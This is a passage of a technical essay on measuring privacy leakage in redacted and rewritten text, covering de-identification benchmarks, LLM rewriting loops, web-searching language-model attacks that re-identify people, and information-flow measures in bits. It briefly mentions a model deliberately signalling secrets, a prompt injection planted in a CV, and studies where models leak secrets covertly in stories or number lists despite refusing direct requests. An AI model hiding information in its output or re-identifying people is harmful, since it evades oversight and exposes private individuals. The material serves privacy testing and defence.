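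*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) describes a contest held in 2006 by the research project Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside (i2b2). The organisers replaced the real identifiers in 889 hospital discharge summaries with invented ones. They deliberately made many names unfamiliar, and gave some patients and doctors names that are also medical terms. Seven teams trained their systems on 669 of the records, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 220.

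The best systems scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall word by word. But the system that did best on locations missed 38 of 119 entirely. Locations made up only about 2% of the identifiers, so these misses hardly affected the overall score. Uzuner and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to other hospitals, because almost all the records used a title before a patient's name and the systems had learned to depend on it.

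A second i2b2 contest followed in 2014, with 1,304 records. The winner's recall was 96.3%, and the neural network of Dernoncourt and colleagues later reached 97.4%, with precision of 98.3%. Philter combines word lists and patterns with a program that identifies parts of speech, and was designed to prioritize recall. Norgeot and colleagues report recall of 99.9% on the 2014 test records and 99.5% on 2,000 notes from their own hospital. The first figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Norgeot's team reclassified some items, such as years and country names, as safe. Philter's precision was about 78% on both sets, so more than a fifth of what it removed was harmless.

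### Details that identify in combination

Court judgments are harder to anonymize than medical records, because they describe many people and no official list covers what might identify them. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) presents a test built from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Twelve law students each received a judgment and the name of one person in it, and marked whatever could help a determined outsider identify that person.

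The students separated direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or case number, identifies someone by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as a birth date, employer or home town, do so only in combination. For example, gender, birth date and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of Americans. The students marked 4% of the 155,006 pieces of personal information in the judgments as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and thought the rest could stay.

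Pilán and colleagues count an identifier as protected only if the program removes every mention of it. By this measure Presidio, a Microsoft tool, protected 46% of the direct identifiers in the test set, although its recall per word was 71%. It missed every case number, which anyone can look up. A tagger they trained on other court judgments protected all the direct identifiers and 92% of the quasi-identifiers.

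When several students marked the same judgment, they agreed only about two-thirds of the time on whether an item was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or harmless. Some of this disagreement was reasonable, since a person can be protected in more than one way. Removing the employer may make it safe to leave the town in, or the other way round. Pilán and colleagues therefore kept every student's choices and scored the programs against all of them.

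### Results for language models

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, where annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall and precision, at 96% and 88%. DeepSeek V3.2 had 98% recall but made 2,264 unnecessary removals, compared with Sonnet's 679. Two systems built to remove identifiers had only 76% and 80% recall, though the first normally uses a list of each patient's known details, which was not provided in this test.

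The models did worst on the hospital's own shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Abbreviations, building names and similar local terms made up 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses. Naming these categories in the prompt reduced those misses to 13 but also lowered overall precision from 88% to 81%. The researchers had found the categories by studying errors on the same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller.

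Locations remain difficult to detect in general. *SHIELD* (2026) covers a more varied set of 1,381 notes. The best models averaged 90% recall across the types of identifier, but none found more than 66% of the locations.

One of Burkin's tests used half of the nursing notes on which Neamatullah and colleagues developed deid, so the new system can be compared directly with the older software. The new system, which combines a small language model running on one workstation with patterns and a trained tagger, missed 10 of 889 identifiers, while deid missed 24. This difference is too small to be statistically reliable, though deid had word lists built from those notes. The new system's precision was only about 54%. Without the tagger, precision rose to 83% and recall fell from 98.9% to 96.5%.

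In Burkin's development tests, asking the model to check its own findings made it reject so many real identifiers that recall fell by 25 percentage points, while precision rose by only three. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several passes or several models, and none beat a single well-written prompt on the combined score. They argue that a second pass has no information the first one lacked. More capable models are now available and may well do better, but a hospital will probably still have to explain its shorthand to them.

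### From identifiers to documents

A hospital releases whole documents, and one missed name can be enough to identify a patient. Suppose recall per identifier is r, a document has n identifiers, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that the software removes every identifier is then rⁿ. At 99% recall and 20 identifiers,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so about 18 documents in 100 leak something. Twenty is a realistic number. The 2014 i2b2 test set has 11,462 identifiers in 514 records, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, or about 22 each. The discharge summaries in Burkin's second test average 59.

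| Recall per identifier | Fully cleaned, 20 identifiers each | Fully cleaned, 60 identifiers each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

On those discharge summaries, Burkin's system had 95.3% recall, or nearly three misses per summary. It may miss fewer identifiers in real hospital notes, because almost all the misses were invented names that Burkin had put into blanks where the context didn't show what the original text had been.

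One cause tends to produce several misses, so in practice misses are not independent. A program that can't recognize an abbreviation will miss it in every note where it appears. All six patient-name words that Philter missed in the 2,000 hospital notes came from one patient, whose six-word name appeared twice in the same note.

At the same recall, the number of leaking documents can vary a great deal depending on how the misses cluster. In 100 documents with 20 identifiers each, software with 99% recall misses 20 identifiers. If the misses are independent, they are spread over about 18 documents. If they all fall in one document, the software has removed nothing from that document and the other 99 are clean. A hospital therefore needs to count leaking documents directly. It should also check whose documents they are, since people with unusual names may be exposed repeatedly.

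For the same reason, adding a second system helps less than it would if the systems' misses were independent. Among the four best models that Palacios and colleagues tested, about a fifth of the misses were common to all four. If two systems each missed 1% of identifiers independently, both would miss only one identifier in 10,000.

Some hospitals replace the identifiers they find with realistic invented ones, so that a reader can't easily tell a missed identifier from an invented one. Others make researchers promise not to try to identify patients, which Uzuner and colleagues described as a popular approach in 2007. Both precautions make a missed identifier less likely to do harm, though neither raises recall.

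### What recall leaves out

Researchers calculate recall from the identifiers that annotators marked, so it doesn't count any that the annotators overlooked. The models that Palacios and colleagues tested removed 414 items that nobody had marked. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers. The researchers then had the ten notes with the most disagreement marked again, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. This lowered Sonnet's recall on those notes, with the original prompt, from 97% to 85%. The drop would probably be smaller on notes with less disagreement.

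In that case an expert could at least settle what belonged on the list. Two people who check a note for telephone numbers will nearly always agree, and the same is true for most of HIPAA's 18 types of identifier. The 18 types give a hospital a release rule it can check, and recall is a fair measure of how well software follows that rule.

Details outside the list can still identify a patient, so Pilán and colleagues call following it de-identification rather than anonymisation. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital data that contained no names or addresses, where news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Privacy concerns also ended the circulation of records from a 2016 de-identification contest, according to *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*.

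The firm's memo has the same weakness. If software removes all four identifiers, it reads:

> The (place) site will close on (date). (Name), who runs the loading bay there, reported the closure. Chilled deliveries to the coast will run three days late in (date).

Recall is 100% by any method of counting. But "chilled" and "coast" still identify Harwick, and a contractor who has delivered there probably knows who runs the loading bay.

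The firm's real rule is closer to "nothing that reveals the site or the source". Whether a phrase breaks that rule depends on what the reader already knows, which annotators can only guess. High recall against their marks would show that the software matches their guesses, and the same is true of programs that learn from reviewers' marks to flag sensitive government records. A better test is to have someone try to work out the site or the source from the cleaned text. The firm could add job descriptions and types of goods to its list so that software removes them, but someone has to notice first that they matter, and the next memo may reveal a site through some other detail.

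## Testing rewritten text against readers who infer

The cleaned memo contains none of the listed identifiers, but a reader can still identify Harwick from it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write a specification for removing private information from free text, because what needs removing depends on the context.

Recall can also mislead when a text reveals the same fact twice. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that he was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. Software that removes only one of these statements has a recall of about half, but a reader can still work out his age from the other. Staab and colleagues therefore judge a cleaned text by whether a strong language model can still infer what the software was supposed to hide.

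A tester can do the same for any release rule by giving an attacker, either a person or a model, the released text and whatever outside knowledge real readers might have. The text fails if the attacker recovers something the rule protects.

### Summaries written under instruction

The simplest way to rewrite a document is to ask a model for a summary without private details. In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) tested this with six models that newer ones have since overtaken. They used hospital records and refugee cases whose publishers had already removed the identities, so the researchers had GPT-4o insert invented names, ages, dates and places.

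GPT-4o included some personal detail in almost all its summaries of hospital records when it wasn't asked to protect privacy. When it was told to leave such details out, 71% of its summaries still contained some, although they contained only 3% of the private words in the records. DeepSeek's chat model leaked personal details in 47% of its summaries, and in 62% when it was shown examples of good private summaries.

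Two doctors also wrote private summaries of 74 of the records. The only detail they leaked was the patient's sex, through pronouns, at a rate of 4%. On the same records, GPT-4o leaked the patient's sex at a rate of 8% and locations at 12%.

The automatic count was strict because the model doing it was told to include every age, date and pronoun. People found far fewer leaks. In 200 summaries by two of the most private models, they found personal details from the source in only five.

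Both counts were of explicit details. One DeepSeek summary described a retired engineer who lives with a spouse, and gave the illnesses of both parents. It contained no name, date or place, but one human reader thought such a family history could help someone identify the patient.

### Guessing and rewriting in turns

Staab and colleagues use one model to find such clues and another to remove them. The first model reads the text, guesses each attribute on a list, such as the writer's age or location, and explains its reasoning. The second receives the guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them. The first model then guesses again from the new version alone. The loop ends when the first model can no longer guess any attribute on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds.

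Suppose the firm runs this loop on the cleaned memo, with the site and the source on the list of things to hide, and gives the guesser a table of its 16 sites. The guesser answers "Harwick" because no other coastal site handles chilled goods, so the rewriter deletes "chilled". That leaves four coastal sites, and the rewriter deletes "to the coast". It also changes the manager of the loading bay to "an employee". The text now reads:

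> A site will close. An employee reported the closure. Deliveries will run three days late in May.

The guesser can no longer name the site or the source, but the text still reveals that a site will close, and the firm's guide forbids telling contractors about any site closure. The loop left that sentence in because the closure itself was not on its list.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with eight attributes to hide. GPT-4, acting as the attacker, guessed 87% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked the identifiers. After five rounds of the loop, with GPT-4 as both guesser and rewriter, the attacker guessed 42%. A rewriter that never saw the guesses did worse after five rounds than the loop did after two. Fifty study participants rated the loop's texts 0.89 for readability on a scale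 from 0 to 1, and Azure's texts 0.38.

Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after the rewriter has removed every direct reference to her sex. Broad facts were harder to hide than narrow ones. After three rounds, the attacker got 46% of countries right, but only 1% of cities.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested the loop against attackers that could search the web. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. The researchers chose 53 whose speakers an AI agent had already identified, as far as experts could verify, and rewrote them in several ways.

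In their own method, AURA, a model first searches the web for details that might identify this speaker. It adds these to the eight standard attributes, and a loop like Staab's finds the passages to change. A model then writes several replacements for those passages only, and the system picks the version that leaks least, breaking ties by usefulness.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
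|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 97% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87% |
| Staab's loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66% |
| AURA, using GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72% |

The last column gives the share of fact combinations that a separate model could still recover. There were 4,758 combinations, each linking the speaker's background to something in the interview.

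AURA's privacy advantage probably comes mostly from its longer list of details to hide. When Li and colleagues restricted AURA to the eight standard attributes, the attackers identified between 8 and 14 speakers, about as many as with Staab's loop. The detailed instructions, which covered what to preserve as well as what to change, left about twice as many speakers identifiable as the short instructions did.

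### What the attackers knew

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, assumed that the attacker knows three facts about a patient, perhaps from social media or personal acquaintance. They drew the facts at random from the patient's record and reworded them. A search program then looked for the cleaned record that best matched the facts, and a language model measured how much of the original record that match revealed.

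An attack recovered 74% of the information in patient descriptions from medical exam questions after Azure's tool had cleaned them. It recovered 85% from the uncleaned descriptions, so the tool achieved very little. After Staab's loop, the attack recovered 47%.

The results depended on which facts the attacker knew. When the attacker knew the first three facts in a record, which often included age and sex, the program matched 39% of the records that the loop had rewritten. When the attacker knew the last three, which were more often details such as laboratory results, it matched 64%. The loop hid ages better than test results, so a tester who gave the attacker only ages and sexes would have overestimated the loop's safety.

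*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had a list of possible people. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. Their system summarised each account, found the 100 summaries most similar to a profile, and had one model choose the best match and another check it. It found 45% of the matches at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

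Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent web access but no list of candidates. It identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from summaries of their posts, for one to four dollars each. These users had all publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers expect that most anonymous writers would be harder to identify.

Attacking models can also use information from their training. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people, which let them check every answer. With web search, the five best attackers identified 47–48% of the speakers. Without search, three models identified 15–28%. Disconnecting a model from the internet therefore does not remove its outside information.

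### Rival states and redacted documents

Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, argues that rival states can use language models to guess the redacted text in official documents. Klein formerly chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which oversees American intelligence agencies. He starts from the fact that language models learn by predicting text, which is also what someone does when guessing a redacted word.

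China and Russia may already have plenty of material for training such a model, including the files Edward Snowden took, other stolen documents and earlier official releases. The model could suggest likely words for each gap, and an analyst could discard the bad guesses. Klein thinks a few good guesses would justify the effort even if most were wrong.

A redacted document also gives the guesser clues. The text around a black box provides context, and the size of the box shows roughly how long the missing words are. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) reports that the exact positions of the letters in a PDF can narrow down a name further. Officials may have habits of wording that they don't notice but a model could detect, like the word order that gives away coastal sites in the firm's notices. If a state obtained both the redacted and full versions of some documents, it could train a model on the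 differences.

Klein also warns that a release that is safe today may not be safe against next year's models. He gives no measurements, but Wen and Li's results support him. They selected 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved, then masked the names and other identifiers with Presidio. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 27% of the speakers, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79%. The older model's small size may explain some of this difference. Still, anyone who had tested those interviews with GPT-4.1 Mini in 2025 would have badly underestimated the risk a year later.

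Direct tests of guessing hidden words are more modest. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial in which Claude tried to recover personal details from 100 messages. Claude recovered 1.5% of the details hidden behind visible placeholders, and none when software had replaced them with realistic fake ones. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) proposes having a model fill each gap in many ways and treating the text as safer if more of the results are plausible.

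Neither test gives the model anything like a collection of stolen files, though such files can greatly affect what it can infer. In the memo, a model with no information about the firm could fill the gap before "site" with the name of any town, so the text would look very safe, but a model with the firm's list of sites would have only one plausible answer.

The success of the web-searching attackers may not carry over to state secrets, however. Wen and Li found that once a search returned a page naming the speaker, the attacker gave the right answer 91% of the time. An intelligence service that guesses the name of a secret programme usually cannot confirm the guess with a web search, though it may be able to confirm it through spies.

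Klein wants agencies to test proposed releases against models trained on whatever rivals are likely to have. For new documents, he suggests replacing black boxes with short descriptions in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do, because the descriptions don't reveal the length of the missing text. Agencies could also publish summaries instead of redacted originals, but he expects the public would not trust them. He rejects a drastic cut in releases for the same reason.

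### Designing a test for the memo

If an attacker identifies Harwick from a notice and can explain how, the firm knows that the notice leaks and which words to change. If the attack fails, a different attacker may still succeed. In Li and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody from the AURA rewrites in the table, while GPT-5.4-mini identified six people from the same texts.

The firm should therefore test each notice with several strong models from different developers and count it as leaking if any of them succeeds. The average success rate can be much lower than the share of texts on which at least one model succeeds. When Wen and Li replaced true details in the 143 interviews with false ones, the average attacker identified 34% of the speakers and the best 57%, but at least one attacker succeeded on 99 interviews (69%).

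Some of the attackers should be models that played no part in the rewriting, since a rewriter may learn to defeat only the attacker it works with. In Staab and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rated its own final rewrites about four percentage points more favourably than other strong models did. *GRASP* (2026) describes training one small model to rewrite a text, attack it and judge the result, so the text never has to leave the user's computer. But the model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the text is safe. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) instead tests a small local rewriter against a separate, much larger attacker.

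The tester must also make sure the attackers are really trying. When Wen and Li told the models to respect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, even though its searches had found the speaker's name in 62% of the interviews. A tester who looked only at its answers would have thought the texts were safe.

When choosing what outside knowledge to give the attackers, the firm should start with what its contractors could have. One attacker might get the public list of sites, another the earlier notices, and a third what a regular driver to Harwick knows, including who runs the loading bay. The firm should also ask each attacker to guess the site without seeing the notice. If an attacker names Harwick, perhaps because the site is known to be losing money, the notice did not reveal it.

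One memo is too few for a test, because the attacker may guess right or wrong by luck. The firm could write ten memos about each of its 16 sites and run the rewriter on all 160. An attacker guessing at random would name the right site for about 10 of them. If the notices still revealed whether the site was on the coast, the attacker would have a one-in-four chance on the 40 memos about coastal sites and a one-in-12 chance on the other 120, and would get about 20 right. The attacker should also give a probability for each site. Even after narrowing the choice to the four coastal sites, it would guess wrong three times out of four, so a loop that stopped at the first wrong guess would usually leave "coast" in the text.

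The firm also needs to measure usefulness, because a blank notice would withstand every attack. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 personal, corporate and government texts. It scores a model on how many of the facts forbidden by a given policy the model removes, and how many of the others it keeps. More advanced models were better at removing the forbidden facts, but keeping the rest remained difficult. For the memo, the only fact to keep is that deliveries will be disrupted next quarter.

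Another way to measure usefulness is to give readers a task. Xin and colleagues had a model answer the exam questions that went with their patient descriptions. It got 69% right with the originals, 62% after Staab's loop and 44% with no description. Without the last figure, 62% might look much better than it is. The firm could similarly ask contractors how many spare drivers they would hire, with and without the notice.

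A usefulness test should also check that the notice is true. Replacing "Harwick" with "Aldbury" would fool many attackers, but it could convince the staff at Aldbury that they were about to lose their jobs. Wen and Li raise the same objection to defences that lead an attacker to the wrong person.

Even a careful test covers only the attackers and knowledge the firm thought of, whereas differential privacy offers a guarantee against any attacker. The firm should at least keep its test memos and run them again whenever a stronger model comes out. It can't take back notices it has already sent, but it can fix the rewriter before sending more.

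## Measuring leakage in bits

If an attacker can name the right site for 20 of the firm's 160 test notices, when guessing would get about 10 right, the firm knows that its notices leak. But it doesn't know how the leak compares with another sanitizer's or how fast it would grow as more notices go out. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure leakage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so it takes four bits to pick out one site from 16.

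### The sanitizer as a channel

The theory treats a sanitizer as a channel, a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each entry is P(y | x), the probability of output y when the secret is x, so every row adds up to 1. A program that makes no random choices has a single 1 in each row, while a language model spreads the probability in each row over many possible texts. The table describes only the sanitizer's behaviour, so the same measures apply to a person, a program or a model.

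The measures also depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Let π(x) be the probability the reader gave to secret x, which is 1/16 for every site. We also assume that any closure would disrupt deliveries, so the permitted sentence reveals nothing about which site will close.

Shannon leakage is the average fall in the reader's uncertainty. His uncertainty before he sees the output is

H = Σ π(x) log₂ (1/π(x)),

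which is 4 bits for the firm's 16 sites. To get the leakage, apply the same formula to his revised probabilities after each output, average the results over all the outputs, and subtract that average from H.

Min-entropy leakage considers only the reader's best single guess. His chance of being right is V before he sees the output and, on average, V′ afterwards:

V = maxₓ π(x)

V′ = Σ_y maxₓ π(x) P(y | x)

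leakage = log₂ (V′/V)

| What the sanitizer does | Chance of guessing the site | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the permitted sentence | 1 in 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Adds only "coastal" or "inland" | 1 in 8 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Names the site in 5% of runs, otherwise reveals nothing | 0.109 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Always names the site | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, a reader's chance of guessing the site rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4 after seeing "coastal", but only to 1 in 12 after seeing "inland". Coastal sites make up a quarter of the total, so the average chance is ¼ × ¼ + ¾ × 1/12 = 1/8. This is double the original chance, so the leakage is 1 bit, although a reader who sees "coastal" gains 2 bits. Differential privacy avoids this averaging by setting a limit, epsilon, that applies to every output.

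In the third row, the reader is certain 5% of the time and has to guess the rest of the time, so V′ = 0.05 + 0.95/16 ≈ 0.109. This is 1.75 times the original chance, which gives a leakage of log₂ 1.75 ≈ 0.81 bits. The Shannon figure is 5% of 4 bits, or 0.2 bits.

### A small number for a serious leak

Shannon's measure was the usual choice until Smith argued against it in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). He compared two programs, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works out the comparison for a random 64-bit secret. The first program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits.

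Someone who sees the first program's output can guess the secret correctly more than an eighth of the time, compared with a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance after seeing the second's. Yet the second program looks slightly worse by Shannon's measure, leaking 9 bits to the first's 8.2 or so, because the measure averages over all runs and the first program reveals almost nothing in seven-eighths of them. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

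A language model that usually withholds secrets is more like the first program, so low Shannon leakage is weak evidence that it is safe.

Min-entropy leakage can also be the same for programs that pose different risks. Smith's third program always prints everything except the last three bits of the secret, and it leaks about 61 bits, as the first program does. An attacker allowed eight guesses would prefer the third program, because he is certain to find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, he might prefer the first, because he can tell when he has the secret and avoid guessing when he doesn't.

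### Partial and costly guesses

A gain function describes the attacker's goal by assigning a value g(w, x) to guess w when the secret is x. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, and the leakage compares that gain before and after he sees the output. A gain of 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else gives min-entropy leakage again. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) lists other uses, such as giving credit for a close or partial guess, allowing several attempts, and penalizing mistakes.

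Suppose a journalist gains 1 if he names the right site in print, loses 1 if he names the wrong one, and can also print nothing. Learning that the site is coastal doesn't help him, because he would still be wrong three times out of four. He gains an average of 0.05 from the model that names the site in 5% of runs. He therefore prefers the sanitizer with the lower min-entropy leakage.

The journalist's best expected gain was zero before he saw anything, so leakage here has to be measured as a difference rather than a ratio. The choice can matter a great deal. Alvim and colleagues describe a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, that reveals one user's password. An attacker who wants the whole list improves his chance from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. An attacker who wants any single password goes from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. The ratio gives a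 leakage of 10 bits in both cases, so a firm that reports leakage in bits should also report the probabilities before and after the leak.

### A limit that holds for any component

Suppose the component can produce only k different outputs. No probability is more than 1, so removing P(y | x) from the formula for V′ can only make it larger:

V′ = Σ_y maxₓ π(x) P(y | x) ≤ Σ_y maxₓ π(x) = kV.

Dividing by V and taking logarithms gives

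leakage ≤ log₂ k.

The limit holds even if the model is badly trained, controlled by a prompt injection or deliberately signalling to a contractor, because the proof assumes nothing about the model. With two possible notices, the limit is 1 bit, so a yes-or-no answer can at most double the average chance of guessing the site. But k must count every outcome the reader can distinguish, including a refusal or a late reply.

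Someone who knows the whole table can calculate a tighter limit, called min-capacity, by adding up the largest entry in each column and taking the base-2 logarithm. The model that names the site in 5% of runs has 17 possible outputs, so the simple limit is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The largest entry is 0.05 in each of the 16 name columns and 0.95 in the column for the neutral sentence. These 17 entries add up to 1.75, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.75, or about 0.81 bits.

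Min-capacity limits the leakage for any prior beliefs the reader holds and any gain function without negative values. The limit does not apply to the journalist, because his gain function includes losses. Alvim and colleagues also prove that it covers facts that are merely correlated with the secret. For example, if the closure makes it likely that the firm will lose a large customer, the notice cannot leak more about the customer than the limit allows. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) proves a similar limit for readers who try to guess any function of the secret.

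The limit gives less protection when the reader already knows a lot. A contractor who thinks there is an even chance that Harwick will close needs only one more bit to be certain.

Counting possible outputs gives no useful limit on leakage when the output is free text. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, and log₂ 10³⁰ is about 100 bits. Even if only a tiny fraction of those sequences make sense, more than enough remain to encode the site, the source and the closing date. The model may leak very little, but the firm would have to establish that another way.

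### Repeated releases

If the firm makes n releases and each has k possible outputs, the reader can see at most kⁿ different sequences, so the limit grows to n log₂ k bits. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) use a similar rule for Shannon's measure to estimate the fewest queries an attack needs, and find that doubling the leakage per query roughly halves that number. The running total in Minimum-Necessary Communication serves the same purpose but adds up estimated risks rather than bits.

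How quickly a reader approaches the limit depends on the questions. Smith compares guessing a password with a binary search. If a contractor asks "Is it Harwick?", then "Is it Aldbury?" and so on, four answers can distinguish only five cases, and his chance of naming the site rises to 5 in 16. Four questions that each halve the list distinguish all 16 sites. However, a single question of either kind leaks exactly 1 bit when asked alone.

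A model that makes random choices can also leak more when someone repeats the same request. Suppose contractors can rerun the model that names the site 5% of the time, or can compare notices it wrote separately for each of them. The chance that at least one of n independent runs names the site is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Independent runs | Site named at least once | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
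| 1 | 5% | 0.2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 5 | 23% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 92% | 3.7 | 3.9 |

If the firm runs the model once and gives everyone the same notice, the leakage stays at 0.8 bits however many people read it.

### Estimating leakage from samples

The table for a language model would need a column for every possible text, so nobody can write it down. The firm can only run the model on many secrets and study the outputs.

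The simplest method estimates each entry by counting how often an output appears. This works for a short list of notices but can fail badly for free text. If all 160 test notices are different, each one appears with only one site. The estimated leakage would then be 4 bits, as if every notice identified its site, even if the model's output did not depend on the site.

A better method trains an attacker on some of the notices and tests it on the rest. No attacker's long-run success rate can exceed V′, the rate of the best possible guesser, so the result is a lower limit on leakage, apart from sampling error. An attacker who gets 20 of 160 test notices right has a success rate of 1 in 8, which corresponds to 1 bit of leakage. With so few notices, luck could easily move the score between about 12 and 28, or from 0.3 to 1.5 bits.

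*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) turned such attackers into a general tool for measuring leakage. One of its methods finds the training output most similar to the observed one and guesses the secret that produced it. If the number of possible outputs is finite, the method's error rate converges to that of the best possible guesser as the training data grows. On one artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, it needed 333 samples to come within 5% of the right answer, while counting needed 35,016.

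Cherubin and colleagues also tested F-BLEAU on real locations disguised with random noise. In one case, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. F-BLEAU estimated 1.86 bits, and an older tool based on counting estimated 2.59.

The method depends on similar outputs coming from the same secret. When Cherubin and colleagues built a system in which neighbouring outputs came from different secrets, the method needed more samples than counting did. Notices may have the same problem, since "Deliveries will be disrupted" and "Deliveries to the coast will be disrupted" are alike by most measures of similarity but could come from different secrets. Cherubin and colleagues cite a theorem that no estimator is the fastest for every system, and recommend running several. Their tool gives no confidence intervals. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) extends this kind of estimation to gain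 functions.

Two tools can disagree about whether a system leaks at all. In data on the response times of European passports, the older tool found no evidence of leakage for two countries, but F-BLEAU's attackers identified the passport 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Shannon leakage is even harder to establish when the secret is large. Several popular estimators train a neural network to find a lower bound. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if such a bound must hold with high confidence for every possible system, then with N samples it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A million samples could therefore certify at most about 47 bits, however much the system leaked. That is plenty when the secret is one site out of 16, but not when it is the full contents of a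 long report. The paper also proposes an estimator that can give realistic values for large leaks, but those values are not guaranteed to be upper or lower bounds.

| Method | What the result establishes |
|---|---|
| Counting the possible outputs | Upper limit |
| Min-capacity, from a known table | Upper limit |
| Counting outputs in samples | Right with enough data; can be too high or too low before then |
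| Attacker tested on new samples | Lower limit, apart from sampling error |
| Neural estimators of Shannon leakage | Lower limit at best |
| McAllester and Stratos's estimator | Neither |
| GIF | Upper limit, but only for very small changes to the input |

The bits in the last row measure something different. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, an instruction planted in a job applicant's CV scores 82 bits, but this does not mean a reader could recover 82 bits of the CV.

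### Leaks in text that mentions nothing secret

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without hinting at it. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second copy of the model, shown two of them, picked the one written with a given word up to 79% of the time. That is a leakage of at least 0.67 bits out of a possible 1. When the guesser had to name the word within 20 attempts, it succeeded for 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6.

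When given a stronger instruction to avoid any theme connected with the word, most models wrote stories so remote from it that the guesser usually chose wrongly. The guesser's accuracy for GPT-5.4 fell from 42% to 9%. A reader who knew this could reverse every answer and be right 91% of the time, so the leakage in this test rose from at least 0.22 bits to at least 0.87. But under the same instruction, guessers named the exact word in only two of 210 trials across all seven models, down from 45. Whether the instruction helped therefore depends on the gain function.

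Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, mainly because the models kept telling the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke for 11 of the 15 secret words and a second joke for the other four. If it always told the same joke for a given word, the choice of joke would leak 1 bit. A guesser looking for related themes would miss this, because neither joke is related to the words.

An attacker trained on a particular model can learn such habits. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to keep a random number secret, then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length. All eight refused when asked for the secret directly. Yet the trained attackers recovered every two-digit secret in the test from the replies of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. The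 four-digit result amounts to 13.0 of a possible 13.3 bits.

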